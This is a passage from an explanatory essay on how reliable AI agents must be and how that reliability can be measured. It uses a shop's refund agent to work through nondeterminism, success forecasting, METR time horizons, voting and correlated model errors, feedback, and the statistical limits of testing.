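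Theorists have found it hard to make this everyday reasoning precise. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *New report* (2015) presents work by Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares on agents that build more intelligent successors. Such an agent has to reason about its successor abstractly, because if it could predict the successor's actions in detail, it would already be as smart as the successor. Demski and Garrabrant compare this to planning a route through a new city without planning the individual steps.

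The usual theory of rational choice does not allow for such partial knowledge, because it assumes that an agent knows everything that follows from what it knows. If the agent knows that its successor will act rationally, it can work out exactly what the successor will do. Fallenstein and Soares reviewed models in which agents rely instead on formal proofs about their successors, but these models also have problems. According to Demski and Garrabrant, agents that trust their future selves because they trust their own reasoning are inconsistent. Agents that trust their future selves without any reason can put a task off forever, always expecting to do it later. The positive results cover only limited kinds of agent, such as those that aim for a good enough outcome. People rely on such forecasts every day, but nobody has a general theory of when they are justified.

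### The same answer every time

An owner who sends the agent the same message twice may get two different replies, and might see this as the main sign that it is unpredictable. A language model writes in small units of text called tokens. It calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the software picks one partly at random. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature zero the software always picks the most probable token, so the same message should produce the same reply, but in practice it often doesn't.

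Part of the reason is rounding. Computers keep only a limited number of digits, so the order of additions can change the result. If a computer adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰, it gets 0, because rounding removes the 0.1. If it subtracts 10²⁰ from 10²⁰ first and then adds 0.1, it gets 0.1. The popular explanation, which the programmer Willison (2025) had also accepted, was that parts of a graphics processor working side by side finish, and so add their numbers, in an unpredictable order.

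*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, gave a different explanation. The calculations that produce a model's reply normally add numbers in a fixed order, so a server that receives exactly the same set of requests will produce the same replies. But servers process many customers' requests together in batches, and the size of a batch depends on how many people are using the service. When a batch is small, the software may split one long sum among several processor cores to keep them busy, which changes the order of the additions and can change the rounding. That is sometimes enough to change which of two almost equally probable tokens is chosen, and the rest of the reply then follows from the new token.

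The lab gave a large Qwen model from Alibaba the same prompt 1,000 times at temperature zero. According to *The Unseen Variable*, an article on the experiment, the model produced 80 different replies. The lab then rewrote the relevant operations to add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size, and all 1,000 replies were identical. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) cites a slowdown of 61.5 per cent for the lab's version and reports an average slowdown of 34.35 per cent for LMSYS's own.

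The repaired model is deterministic, so the same message always produces the same output. If the agent makes a bad payment, the owner can replay the message, see the same mistake and look for its cause. But she still can't say what the model will do with a message that nobody has sent before, because there are far more possible messages than anyone could try. If a missing comma changes the refund, it will change it every time, but she may not find out until a customer leaves out the comma.

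She could predict the agent's output perfectly by first running a copy of the model on each new message. But that would tell her only what the agent is about to pay, and she would still have to check whether the payment was right. In roulette, by contrast, nobody can make the wheel repeat a spin, but casinos can predict their yearly takings well enough to borrow against them.

### Predicting success from outside

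Zhou and colleagues gave a formal definition that explains how a deterministic system can be unpredictable. They forecast a component's *validity*, meaning how good the outcome is, and leave aside what exactly the component will output. In the simplest version, the unpredictability of a component is

Q = min over p̂ in F(b) of the average of S(p̂(V | i, s, u), v)

Here *i* is the case, *s* the system and *u* the user. V is the validity, such as 1 for a correct refund and 0 for a wrong one, and *v* is the value that actually occurs. The forecast p̂ gives the probability of each value. S is a penalty for bad forecasts. One example is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability of success and what happened. F(b) is the set of predictors possible within a budget *b* of data, time and computing power. Q is the lowest average penalty that any predictor in F(b) can achieve.

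Suppose a component succeeds in 70 per cent of cases and nobody can tell which. The best anyone can do is forecast 0.7 every time, for an average penalty of

0.7 × (1 − 0.7)² + 0.3 × (0 − 0.7)² = 0.21

Suppose someone discovers that the component fails exactly when an order contains more than one parcel. The penalty falls to zero, even though the component has not changed. For a deterministic system whose outcomes are also fixed, some computable predictor would always reach zero penalty, but people may not be able to find it or have the computing resources to run it.

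A component that always fails is perfectly predictable, so the paper weighs predictability against success. It defines a *validity envelope* as the largest set of cases in which the component succeeds often enough and the forecasts of its success are good enough. Someone who knows this envelope can make good use of an unreliable component by using it only in those cases.

The forecaster can be a person, the component itself or a separate model. People forecast poorly even when they have relevant information. Zhou and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which language models made more errors on questions that people rated as harder, but people made little use of difficulty when they tried to spot the errors. A component can report its own confidence, but only after the owner runs it, and this confidence may not match its success rate.

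An *assessor* is a separate model trained to forecast whether the agent will succeed. To build one for refunds, the owner would collect past cases, each marked as a success or failure, and describe them using facts available before the agent runs, such as the number of parcels and the length of the message. She would train the assessor on these cases, then let the agent handle only new cases with a good enough forecast. She could also give the assessor the agent's proposed refund before the money is sent. That would make the forecast easier, but she would have to pay to run the agent on every case.

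The paper describes an early example from 2022, in which an assessor predicted whether versions of GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, would succeed at tidying data. The researchers had the assessor reject every case where it estimated less than a 1 per cent chance of success. This avoided 46 per cent of the failures and lost only 1.5 per cent of the correct answers.

An assessor is usually a learned component too, so its forecasts may also fail on unfamiliar cases. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) tested this by keeping whole tasks out of the assessor's training. The assessor forecast a language model's success from ratings of what each question demands, such as reasoning or specialist knowledge. Given one question the model got right and one it got wrong, the assessor gave the first a higher chance of success about 81 per cent of the time,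 compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Its calibration error, the average gap between forecast and actual success rates, was only about 2 percentage points. Two assessors that used the wording of the questions instead ranked such pairs correctly 79 and 74 per cent of the time.

The forecasts were right on average but still mixed up many individual cases. The assessor's ranking got somewhat worse on unfamiliar tasks, and the researchers attributed this mainly to gaps in the range of demands their data covered. They expected broader data to help but had not confirmed this.

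Other results give less reason to expect a forecast of performance on one task to hold for another. *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (2025) covers tasks in which a model estimates the probability of some fact about a person or thing without any worked examples. Models' ratings of their own skill at a task were a comparatively unreliable guide to their performance. Performance also varied widely between tasks based on the same dataset, so a model's success at predicting one column of a table was little help in forecasting its success at another. The models' probabilities for individual cases were usually poorly calibrated, but the more extreme ones were more accurate, so a user could improve the results by ignoring the less extreme ones.

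*Scalable Delphi* (2026) concerns overall success rates. The researchers showed panels of language models how various AI agents had scored on cybersecurity tests, then asked them to forecast the score of an agent left out of that data. On one test, the panel's error was largest when the missing agent was better than every agent it had seen. This is a problem for forecasting the next generation of systems, which are the most likely to fall outside the range of past scores.

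### What the refund agent has to achieve

The shop owner can now write down her requirements:

1. The agent makes at most one wrong payment above $1,000 a year.
2. It makes smaller errors in at most 1 case in 500.
3. It can word its replies as it likes and take the steps in any order.

An error here is any decision or amount that differs from what her written refund rules give, including the refusal of a valid claim. The requirements apply to one fixed version of the model, handling messages in English about kitchen goods and, from the autumn, furniture.

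The agent handles 2,000 requests a day, or 730,000 a year. The second requirement allows it about four errors a day, or 1,460 a year. If they cost $20 each on average, she can set aside $29,200 a year and treat them as a running cost. This requirement limits the failure rate, and she doesn't need to know which customers the errors will affect.

The same rate would not protect her against large payments. If 1 in 100 of those errors came to more than $1,000, she would have about 15 of them a year. So she sets a separate requirement for large errors, which is close to a limit. She would prefer to write "never", but she can survive one wrong payment of that size a year. A ban on all payments above $1,000 would also stop correct refunds for expensive sofas.

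Her third entry lets the agent choose its method, because she cares only about the result. The agent can look for earlier refunds before it checks the delivery record, or handle two orders in one message in a way she hadn't thought of. But this means she can't treat an unfamiliar step as a sign of trouble, just as the passenger on the way to the airport can't treat an unfamiliar turn as one.

She doesn't insist on knowing which cases will fail, though it would help. If an assessor showed that most errors came from orders with several parcels, she could send those to a clerk. But she couldn't rely on an assessor like the one in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* to confirm that the remaining cases met her standard of 1 error in 500, or 0.2 per cent, because its forecasts were off by about 2 percentage points on average.

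## Calculating how reliable each component must be

The shop owner's requirements apply to whole refunds, but each refund takes ten steps, and engineers improve a system one part at a time. She therefore has to turn a requirement for the system into requirements for its steps. If a task succeeds only when all *n* of its steps succeed, and each step succeeds with probability *p* whatever happens at the others, then

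chance that the task succeeds = pⁿ

If a task has 100 steps and each works 99 per cent of the time, the task succeeds only about 37 per cent of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37). For it to succeed 99 per cent of the time, each step can fail only about once in 10,000 attempts.

When failures are rare, the failure rate of the whole chain is close to the sum of its steps' failure rates. The sum never underestimates the chain's failure rate, even if the failures are correlated, because the chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances.

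The owner can tolerate one wrong payment above $1,000 in 730,000 cases a year. That is an error rate of 1.4 in a million per case, or 1.4 in ten million for each of ten steps if it is divided equally. She can tolerate smaller errors far more often.

| Requirement | Per year | Per case | Per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong payments above $1,000 | 1 | 1.4 in a million | 1.4 in ten million |
| Smaller errors | 1,460 | 1 in 500 | 1 in 5,000 |

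She can divide the allowance unequally. The step that replies to the customer can't cause a large wrong payment, so she can leave it out of the first budget and give its share to the step that calculates the amount.

She should also decide whether "one a year" is an average or a maximum. If large errors occur at random and average one a year, about 26 per cent of years will have two or more. For 95 per cent of years to have at most one, the average must be about 0.36 a year, or one large error in roughly two million cases.

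### Whether agents fail at a constant rate

The formula treats a long task as a series of equally risky steps. Data from METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, can test this assumption. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues, 2025) defines an agent's 50 per cent *time horizon* as the length of task it completes half the time. A task's length is the time it takes a skilled person, so an agent with a two-hour horizon may finish a two-hour task in minutes.

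The philosopher Toby Ord proposed that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of human working time. This is the series formula with minutes as the steps, and it gives

chance of success on a task of length t = (1/2)^(t / T)

where *T* is the 50 per cent horizon. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. As Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, pointed out, the 80 per cent horizon should then be ln 0.8 / ln 0.5, or 0.32, times the 50 per cent horizon. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, had horizons of 59 and 15 minutes, a ratio of 0.25, which he thought close enough given the noise in the data.

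A later Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.5, fits much worse. Its 50 per cent horizon on METR's original set of tasks was 4 hours 49 minutes, so its 80 per cent horizon should have been about 93 minutes, but METR's figure was 27 minutes. METR gets both horizons from a single curve fitted to the agent's results, so the low figure means that the agent's success rate fell unusually slowly as tasks got longer. The agent failed more short tasks and completed more long ones than predicted.

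Differences in difficulty between tasks can produce this pattern. Ord noted in the same paper that some tasks may be riskier per minute than others, and that averaging them would make the failure rate seem to fall as tasks get longer. Suppose half the tasks have a 50 per cent horizon of 10 minutes and the other half have one of 200 minutes. The failure rate is constant within each half, but the whole set has a 50 per cent horizon of about 32 minutes and an 80 per cent horizon of about 7 minutes, a ratio of 0.21.

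METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives direct evidence of such unevenness. An agent using OpenAI's GPT-5, whose horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes, attempted tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours. It always succeeded on about a third of them and always failed on another third, so its 50 per cent success rate came mostly from differences between tasks and only partly from chance. But an equal mix of two kinds of task would match Opus 4.5's ratio only if their horizons differed more than a thousandfold, so that the agent almost never failed on one kind.

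Another possibility is that agents really do become less likely to fail as they get further into a task. Hamilton (2026) refitted METR's data with a curve that allows for this:

chance of success = (1/2)^((t / T)^k)

The failure rate is constant if *k* is 1, as in Ord's model, and declines during the task if *k* is below 1. Hamilton found that *k* was below 1 for every AI model and about 0.37 for people, who seem better at recovering from their mistakes. Because of this result, Ord gave up the constant rate in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* in February 2026. He estimated that *k* is typically about 0.6 for AI agents.

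Hamilton's curve fits the data about as well as the logistic curve METR uses. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) gives an average slope of about 0.6 for the logistic curve, so each doubling of task length multiplies the odds of failure by about 1.8. The two curves differ most at the high success rates that users often need. The table shows each curve's predictions for an agent with Opus 4.5's 50 per cent horizon.

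| Curve | 80 per cent horizon | 99 per cent horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Constant failure rate | 93 minutes | 4 minutes |
| Logistic, METR's average slope | 58 minutes | 86 seconds |
| Declining failure rate, k = 0.6 | 44 minutes | 15 seconds |
| METR's own fit for Opus 4.5 | 27 minutes | Not reported |

Even the declining rate doesn't predict an 80 per cent horizon as short as 27 minutes. Ord had expected Opus 4.5 to have an unusually low *k* and was puzzled when Hamilton's estimate was close to those for other agents. He suspected there was too little data on any single model.

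Measuring a task's length by how long it takes people also causes problems. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI systems. If an agent's success rate is near 80 per cent throughout that range, a small change in its results can greatly change its 80 per cent horizon. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler calculated that a plausible systematic error in the human times would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. Such an error would affect the ratio between two horizons less, since it could shift both in the same direction.

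Newer models have not brought the ratio closer to 0.32. METR's larger set of tasks raised Opus 4.5's 50 per cent horizon by 11 per cent (METR, 2026). In February 2026 METR estimated the horizons of Opus 4.5's successor, Claude Opus 4.6, at 14.5 hours at 50 per cent and 63 minutes at 80 per cent, a ratio of 0.07. METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting the following month, so that ratio is doubtful as well. By May the tasks had become too easy for the leading models, and METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

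In November 2026, METR published an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. It includes much longer tasks and some that call for judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one of these, models designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff judged none of the tests useful. The commentator Naam reports in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that OpenAI's 80 per cent horizon on its own internal work grew far more slowly between June and October than extrapolations from METR's chart implied.

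The shop owner still can't convert a published horizon into an error rate for refunds, because the result depends too much on which curve she uses. Suppose a clerk needs five minutes for a refund and the owner wants at most 1 error in 500. The agent would need a 50 per cent horizon of about 29 hours on the constant-rate model, 109 hours on the logistic curve and about 1,400 hours on the declining-rate curve. METR's tasks are also mostly software work, so even the right curve might not apply to her shop.

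### Voting and shared failures

If no available component is reliable enough, engineers can run several and take a vote. Suppose three components each fail with probability *q*, independently, and the system uses whatever answer at least two of them give. The system fails only if two or more components fail, which happens with probability

3q² − 2q³, or about 3q² when q is small

Three components that each fail 1 time in 100 would together fail about 3 times in 10,000. They could meet the refund agent's tightest requirement, 1.4 failures in ten million steps, even if each component failed once in 4,700 steps.

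The part that counts the votes can fail too. The mathematician John von Neumann dealt with this in *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components* (1956). If the counter gives the wrong output with probability *e*, and each of its three inputs is wrong with probability *q*, its output is wrong with probability

e + (1 − 2e)(3q² − 2q³)

If a chain passes along a yes-or-no value and has a 1 per cent chance of flipping it at each stage, the value is wrong about 43 per cent of the time after 100 stages. If every stage instead takes a vote among three separately produced copies, and each vote counter fails 1 per cent of the time, the error rate settles at about 1.03 per cent however long the chain is. Like the noise margin in a digital circuit, voting at every stage removes small errors before they can build up. This works only if the counter's failure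 rate, *e*, is below one sixth. Above that, errors enter faster than the votes remove them, and the value ends up no more reliable than a coin toss.

The result is never more reliable than the component that does the final count. Von Neumann avoided this limit by carrying each value on a bundle of wires and accepting the value that the great majority of them carried. He needed thousands of wires per bundle to reach error rates low enough for a large computer, but he showed that a machine can be much more reliable than its parts.

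All these calculations assume that the parts fail independently. Suppose instead that a fraction *c* of each component's failures are common-cause failures that strike all three together. The system's failure rate is then about

c·q + 3((1 − c)q)²

With *q* at 1 per cent and *c* at 10 per cent, shared failures contribute 10 failures per 10,000 steps and independent ones about 2.4. The total is four times the simple formula's result, and about 80 per cent of it comes from shared failures. If engineers make each component ten times better without changing *c*, that share rises to 98 per cent. Adding more components can't bring the rate below *c·q*, so voting improves on a single component by at most a factor of ten. To reach 1.4 in ten million, each component would have to fail no more than about once in 730,000 steps, instead of the once in 4,700 given by the simple formula.

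Components that share no parts can still fail together, because some cases are hard for all of them. Suppose the refund agent gets 1 per cent of refunds wrong, and all the errors are on orders that arrive in several deliveries. These make up 2 per cent of orders, and the agent gets half of them wrong. A vote among three copies would also get half of them wrong, so the system would still get 1 per cent of refunds wrong, at three times the price. GPT-5's results on METR's tasks are partly like this, since running it again would not help with the tasks it always fails.

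In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986), John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether separate teams avoid the problem. Students at two universities independently wrote 27 programs from the same specification for an imaginary missile-defence system. Knight and Leveson then ran every program on a million random inputs. Six never failed, and each of the others was right on more than 99 per cent of the inputs.

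On 1,255 inputs, however, two or more programs failed together, about ten times as often as expected if the programs failed independently. On two of those inputs, eight programs failed. The programmers had often made mistakes on the same difficult parts of the problem, such as the geometry of points that lie on a straight line. Voting among three programs still did better on average than using a single program, but nobody could calculate how much better from the programs' separate failure rates.

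### Language models that make the same mistakes

Today's language models have more in common than those students did. Their developers train them on overlapping text, often with similar methods, and sometimes build one model from another. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on average, against 33 per cent if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. For a set of 349 models, the figure was 42 per cent, against 13 per cent at random.

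Choosing models from different companies helped only a little. A Google model and one from Writer, another AI company, gave the same answer on 99.87 per cent of the questions they both got wrong, despite having no publicly stated connection. More accurate models also agreed more in their errors, even after Kim and colleagues controlled for company and, where known, underlying design. If that pattern holds, an owner who replaces three mediocre models with three excellent ones will get fewer errors, but a larger share of those errors will survive a vote.

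The voting formula also needs to account for how often models are wrong on the same question, which agreement among wrong answers leaves out. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) uses a measure that covers both. Among pairs of answers in which at least one is wrong, it measures the share in which both models give the same wrong answer. Two models that fail on the same questions in different ways score low, as they should, because a voting system can detect their disagreement and refer the question to a person.

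*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote among 15 models answered 84.3 per cent of its questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5 per cent correctly. For 98.4 per cent of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but the others often outvoted it because the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time. If the errors had been independent, a majority vote among 15 models that were each right only 75 per cent of the time would have been right about 98 per cent of the time.

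Some of this agreement may come from flawed test questions. If the official answer to a question is wrong, good models will all be marked wrong for giving the right one, which would also make accurate models seem to share more errors. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) mentions flawed questions as one possible explanation for its findings. In that small study of 46 difficult science questions, all four models got the same six wrong. GPT-4.1 and Claude also shared some wrong answers that each gave consistently when asked again, though with so few questions this could have been chance. Flawed questions can't explain all of the agreement, however, and an ambiguous refund rule could mislead several models in the same way.

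Copies of one model are the cheapest kind of redundancy and probably the weakest. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026), a review of methods, cites experiments in which multiplying the separate failure rates of agents built on the same model underestimated how often they failed together.

### A million steps without an error

Copies of a single model can still do very well on a suitable task. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of different-sized disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves (2²⁰ − 1). Leading models that tried to write out a whole solution usually managed five or six disks, then failed almost completely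 as the number rose.

Meyerson and colleagues gave each move to a separate call to GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model. Each call included the rules, the previous move, the current position of the disks and a simple strategy. The strategy was to move the smallest disk one peg clockwise if the last move did not involve it, and otherwise to make the only legal move that used a different disk. The model returned one move and the new position, which went into the next call. No call included the full history of moves, which would have grown longer and more distracting with every move.

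They then had the model answer each step several times, until one answer was *k* votes ahead of every other. In the worst case, where all the wrong answers are the same, the right one wins with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

where *p* is the chance that a single answer is right. Suppose the model gets 1 step in 1,000 wrong. Without voting, it has practically no chance of completing a million steps. With a lead of two votes, the chance is about 35 per cent, and with a lead of three it is 99.9 per cent. The researchers aimed for at least 95 per cent, estimated the error rate from a sample of steps and calculated that they needed a lead of three. The system completed the puzzle without a mistake.

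Voting at each step also kept the cost down. The number of votes needed per step grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, so a much longer puzzle needs only a slightly larger lead. The run took a little over three million calls, because most steps finished after three answers. If each call had handled many moves, two answers would have matched only when every move in them matched. With an error rate of 1 in 1,000, giving each call 10,000 moves would multiply the expected cost by more than 10,000.

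Neither a low price per token nor a low error rate guaranteed a low total cost. Among the proprietary models the researchers compared, GPT-4.1-mini had by far the lowest expected total cost, although o3-mini made the fewest errors per step and GPT-4.1-nano cost the least per token. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20B would have been cheaper still, but the researchers found the service that ran it less reliable, which matters over millions of calls.

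Voting depends on the model making different errors each time, and the researchers checked this before the full run. They ran the model twice on 10,000 random steps and found no step that it got wrong both times. This was encouraging, but with an error rate of around 1 in 1,000, each run would contain only about ten errors, too few to rule out some shared errors. The full run did contain shared errors. If errors had been independent, at most one or two of the million steps should have had wrong answers in both of the first two votes. The researchers found many more such steps when they repaired badly formatted answers and allowed very long ones.

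To fix this, they discarded any answer that was in the wrong format or longer than 750 tokens, and asked again. Long answers usually meant that the model's reasoning had become muddled and circular, and beyond about 700 tokens its error rate rose to roughly 10 per cent. Discarding these answers hardly changed the average error rate, because there were few of them, but it removed many of the steps on which the first two votes were both wrong.

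One step still needed 18 rounds of voting. In the wrong answers the paper prints for that step, the model read the list of disks on a peg from the wrong end, so it mistook the largest disk for the top one and put another disk on it. The right answer eventually won. If the model had misread the list slightly more than half the time, voting would probably have picked the wrong move, and more votes would have made that error more likely.

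The puzzle suited the method in several ways. The question included the strategy, so the model only had to carry it out. Each step had exactly one right answer, so a program could compare votes by checking whether they matched. A short list of disks contained everything the next step needed, and the steps were similar enough that a sample of them gave a good idea of the rest. The researchers could also generate the right answers in advance, because ordinary software can solve the puzzle. They acknowledge this and say they wanted to study how far a model could go, not to find a solution.

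They also tried a version in which the model itself decided how to break up a problem. It scored 100 per cent on multiplying two five-digit numbers and about 95 per cent on six-digit numbers. Multiplication also has a known method and a single right answer, so this extends the result to problems the model splits up itself but doesn't test it on matters of judgement.

The refund agent could use the method for some of its steps. Finding an order number in a message has one right answer, and a confused reply may be recognizable by its length or format. But if the model tends to misread the rule for whether a scratched table counts as "damaged in transit", it will do so in most of its votes, and the wrong decision will win by a wide margin.

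### Correcting errors with feedback

Series and voting calculations apply to errors that a system has to prevent or outvote, but an engineer can also correct an unreliable component's output as it runs. Harold Black of Bell Telephone Laboratories found a way to do this for amplifiers in 1927. A long telephone line needed many amplifiers in series, and each one's gain, the factor by which it strengthened the signal, drifted with age and temperature. If each of 100 amplifiers has a gain 1 per cent too high, the signal at the end is 2.7 times as strong as it should be.

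Black built an amplifier with far more gain than he needed and subtracted a small fraction of its output from its input. If *A* is the gain of the amplifier alone and *β* is the fraction fed back, then

output = A × (input − β × output)

and solving for the output gives an overall gain of

A / (1 + Aβ)

With *A* at 100,000 and *β* at 0.01, the overall gain is 99.9. If the amplifier deteriorates until *A* has halved to 50,000, the overall gain falls by only 0.1 per cent, to 99.8. When *Aβ* is large, the overall gain is close to 1/*β*, so it depends mainly on the feedback path, which engineers can build from simple, stable resistors. The drawback is that an amplifier that could have strengthened the signal 100,000 times now strengthens it only about 100 times.

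This is an appealing model for learned components because it gets a precise result from a part that nobody can describe precisely. But the part must still behave predictably in some ways. The correction must oppose the error, because if its sign reverses, the loop makes errors grow. The part's gain, *A*, must also stay high enough. If it falls to 100, the overall gain drops to 50, half of what the engineer intended.

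The measurement of the output also has to be accurate. If *β* is 1 per cent too low, the output is about 1 per cent too high, and a better amplifier won't help, because the loop makes the output follow the measurement. Finally, the correction has to arrive in time. If it comes too late, the error may already have reversed, so the correction adds to it and the loop can start to oscillate. In 1932 Harry Nyquist, a colleague of Black's, worked out how to tell whether a loop would be stable.

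The shop owner could build a loop of this kind by checking the agent's refunds and adjusting its instructions. The number of complaints would be a biased measurement, because overpaid customers rarely complain. If she adjusted the instructions until complaints stopped, she would teach the agent to overpay. A clerk who rechecked 100 randomly chosen refunds a day would give her a fairer measurement. At her limit of 1 error in 500, the clerk would find about one error every five days, so she could notice within a few months if the rate doubled.

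Large wrong payments should happen only about once a year, so the same clerk would probably never see one in the sample. Even if a customer reported one, the money would already have left the account. For large payments, she needs either an agent that meets the tiny error rate in her budget or something that stops a wrong payment before it goes out.

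## Testing a component without knowing how it works

The shop owner can test the agent by giving it requests whose correct outcome she knows and counting its mistakes, even though she can't find her refund rules in the language model's settings. What she can conclude depends on how many requests she tries and how closely they resemble the ones the agent will get later.

### The rule of three

Suppose the agent gets each request wrong with probability *p*, whatever happens on the others. The chance that it handles *n* requests without a mistake is

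(1 − p)ⁿ

A clean record doesn't show that *p* is zero, but it would be surprising if *p* were large. Statisticians often rule out any value of *p* that would have given the record less than a 5 per cent chance. The borderline value satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When *p* is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, which gives

p ≈ 3/n

By the *rule of three*, if a component gets through *n* independent trials without failing, the tester can claim with 95 per cent confidence that its failure rate is below about 3/*n*. A component with a failure rate at or above that level would pass the test at most one time in twenty. The probability that a particular component that passed is good enough may differ from 95 per cent, because it also depends on how common bad components are. If almost every component on the market were bad, most of those that passed could still be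 bad.

The owner allows smaller errors in 1 case in 500, so she needs 3 × 500 = 1,500 cases without an error. That is less than a day's requests, but a clerk who spends five minutes checking each case will need 125 hours.

A test that allows no mistakes often fails good agents too. An agent that errs once in 1,000 cases, half as often as she permits, has only a 22 per cent chance of passing, and one that errs a tenth as often as she permits has about a 74 per cent chance. She could plan a longer test that allows some errors, with about 2,400 cases for one error or 3,150 for two. But she has to choose the length in advance, because she can't claim 95 per cent confidence if she keeps adding cases until the result looks acceptable.

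Her limit for large wrong payments is 1 in 730,000 requests, so she needs about 2.2 million requests without one, or three years' worth. If the agent handled all of last spring's roughly 180,000 requests without a large error, she could claim a rate below 1 in 60,000, which would still allow twelve large errors a year. Running the same requests again would add little, because the repeats aren't independent trials. She could have a language model write more, but testing on those would measure how the agent handles model-written requests rather than real ones.

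These errors are easier to check for, since a clerk needs to look only at proposed payments above $1,000. But if the clerk overlooks half of the errors, the owner needs twice as many clean cases to support the same claim.

### The case against testing for one in a billion

Supporting a claim that a system meets aviation's target of 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per hour would take three billion failure-free hours of testing, or about 340,000 years. A thousand copies running in parallel would still need 340 years. Two papers argued in 1993 that no refinement of testing would make this feasible.

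In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a system with a 10⁻⁹ chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. On average, it would run for 1.14 million years before failing. The expected wait for the first failure would be 114,000 years if engineers tested ten copies at once, and 114 years if they tested 10,000.

Programmers usually fix the bugs they find, which lowers the failure rate, but testing until it reaches the target would take far too long. Butler and Finelli extrapolated from an earlier experiment on six programs. In one of them, the chance of failure per input fell from 98 per cent after the first fix to 0.08 per cent after the sixth. If that trend continued, the programmers would reach the target after removing 23 bugs. But each bug would be rarer than the last, and so harder to find. Depending on the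 program, the last bug they needed to remove would alone take between 45,000 and 680,000 years to appear.

They found one exception, a system that receives a single input a day and that engineers can test in a tenth of a second per input, which would need only about 1.3 years of testing. They set it aside because flight controls take in ten or more inputs a second. The refund agent is closer to this exception, since each request is separate and the owner can replay a month of them overnight if she pays for enough computing. Her difficulty is finding enough realistic requests and knowing the right answers.

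The other paper started from what an observer should believe after watching a program run without failing. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, assumed a constant failure rate and an observer who knows nothing about it beforehand. After *t₀* hours without a failure, the observer should expect the program to survive another *t* hours with probability

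t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After a program runs for 1,000 hours without failing, there is an even chance that it will last another 1,000. The chance that it will last another million is about 1 in 1,000. We would need to see it run for a billion hours without failing before it had an even chance of lasting another billion.

Someone with good reason to trust the program from the start could claim greater reliability. But Littlewood and Strigini showed that an observer who will test for only 1,000 hours, and wants even odds that the program will run for a million hours without failing, must already believe it is nearly that reliable before the test begins, so the test adds almost nothing.

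That belief might come from the developers' record. If we knew nothing about a development method beforehand, and it has met its target in all *n* previous products, the chance that it will succeed next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes out of ten, the chance of failure is 1 in 12. The formula also assumes that the new product resembles the old ones, and nobody has a good measure of similarity between programs. The same problem arises when a supplier cites its earlier language models as evidence.

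Littlewood and Strigini also cited data from some large software systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error roughly once every 5,000 years of running. Feasible testing would miss most of these faults, and together they can matter even though each is negligible.

### Replies to the 1993 argument

In a retrospective, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) rejected two responses to the argument. Some engineers had concluded that regulators are right to certify software by how its developers worked, since nobody can demonstrate a failure rate of 10⁻⁹. Others thought that failure probabilities make no sense for design faults. But good practice doesn't guarantee an extremely reliable product, and Littlewood and Strigini found little hard evidence of how much it helps. Anyone who claims that one set of practices gives better assurance than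 another is also already making a claim about how often the resulting systems will fail.

Ladkin (2005) concluded that it would be best to give up claims of ultra-low dangerous failure rates that nobody can demonstrate. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argued that engineers can measure software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all. Where they can measure it, engineers who only follow a standard may miss a chance to reduce risk.

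Computers have also become much faster and cheaper since 1993, so engineers can now simulate very long tests. According to Littlewood and Strigini, the main doubts are then about other things, such as whether the simulator is accurate and whether the program that marks the answers can be trusted. They also said they had never proposed a fixed limit, although other writers often credited them with one of 1 failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands. The limit depends on the system, the budget and the confidence someone wants.

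For learned components, the most useful reading of the argument is that a good test record of ordinary length cannot support a claim about very rare disasters. Testing can still provide evidence, since 1,500 refunds are easy to check and a large company could conceivably check 2.2 million. The owner of an opaque component is also in a worse position than the engineers of 1993, who could at least read the code.

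### Driverless cars and software changes

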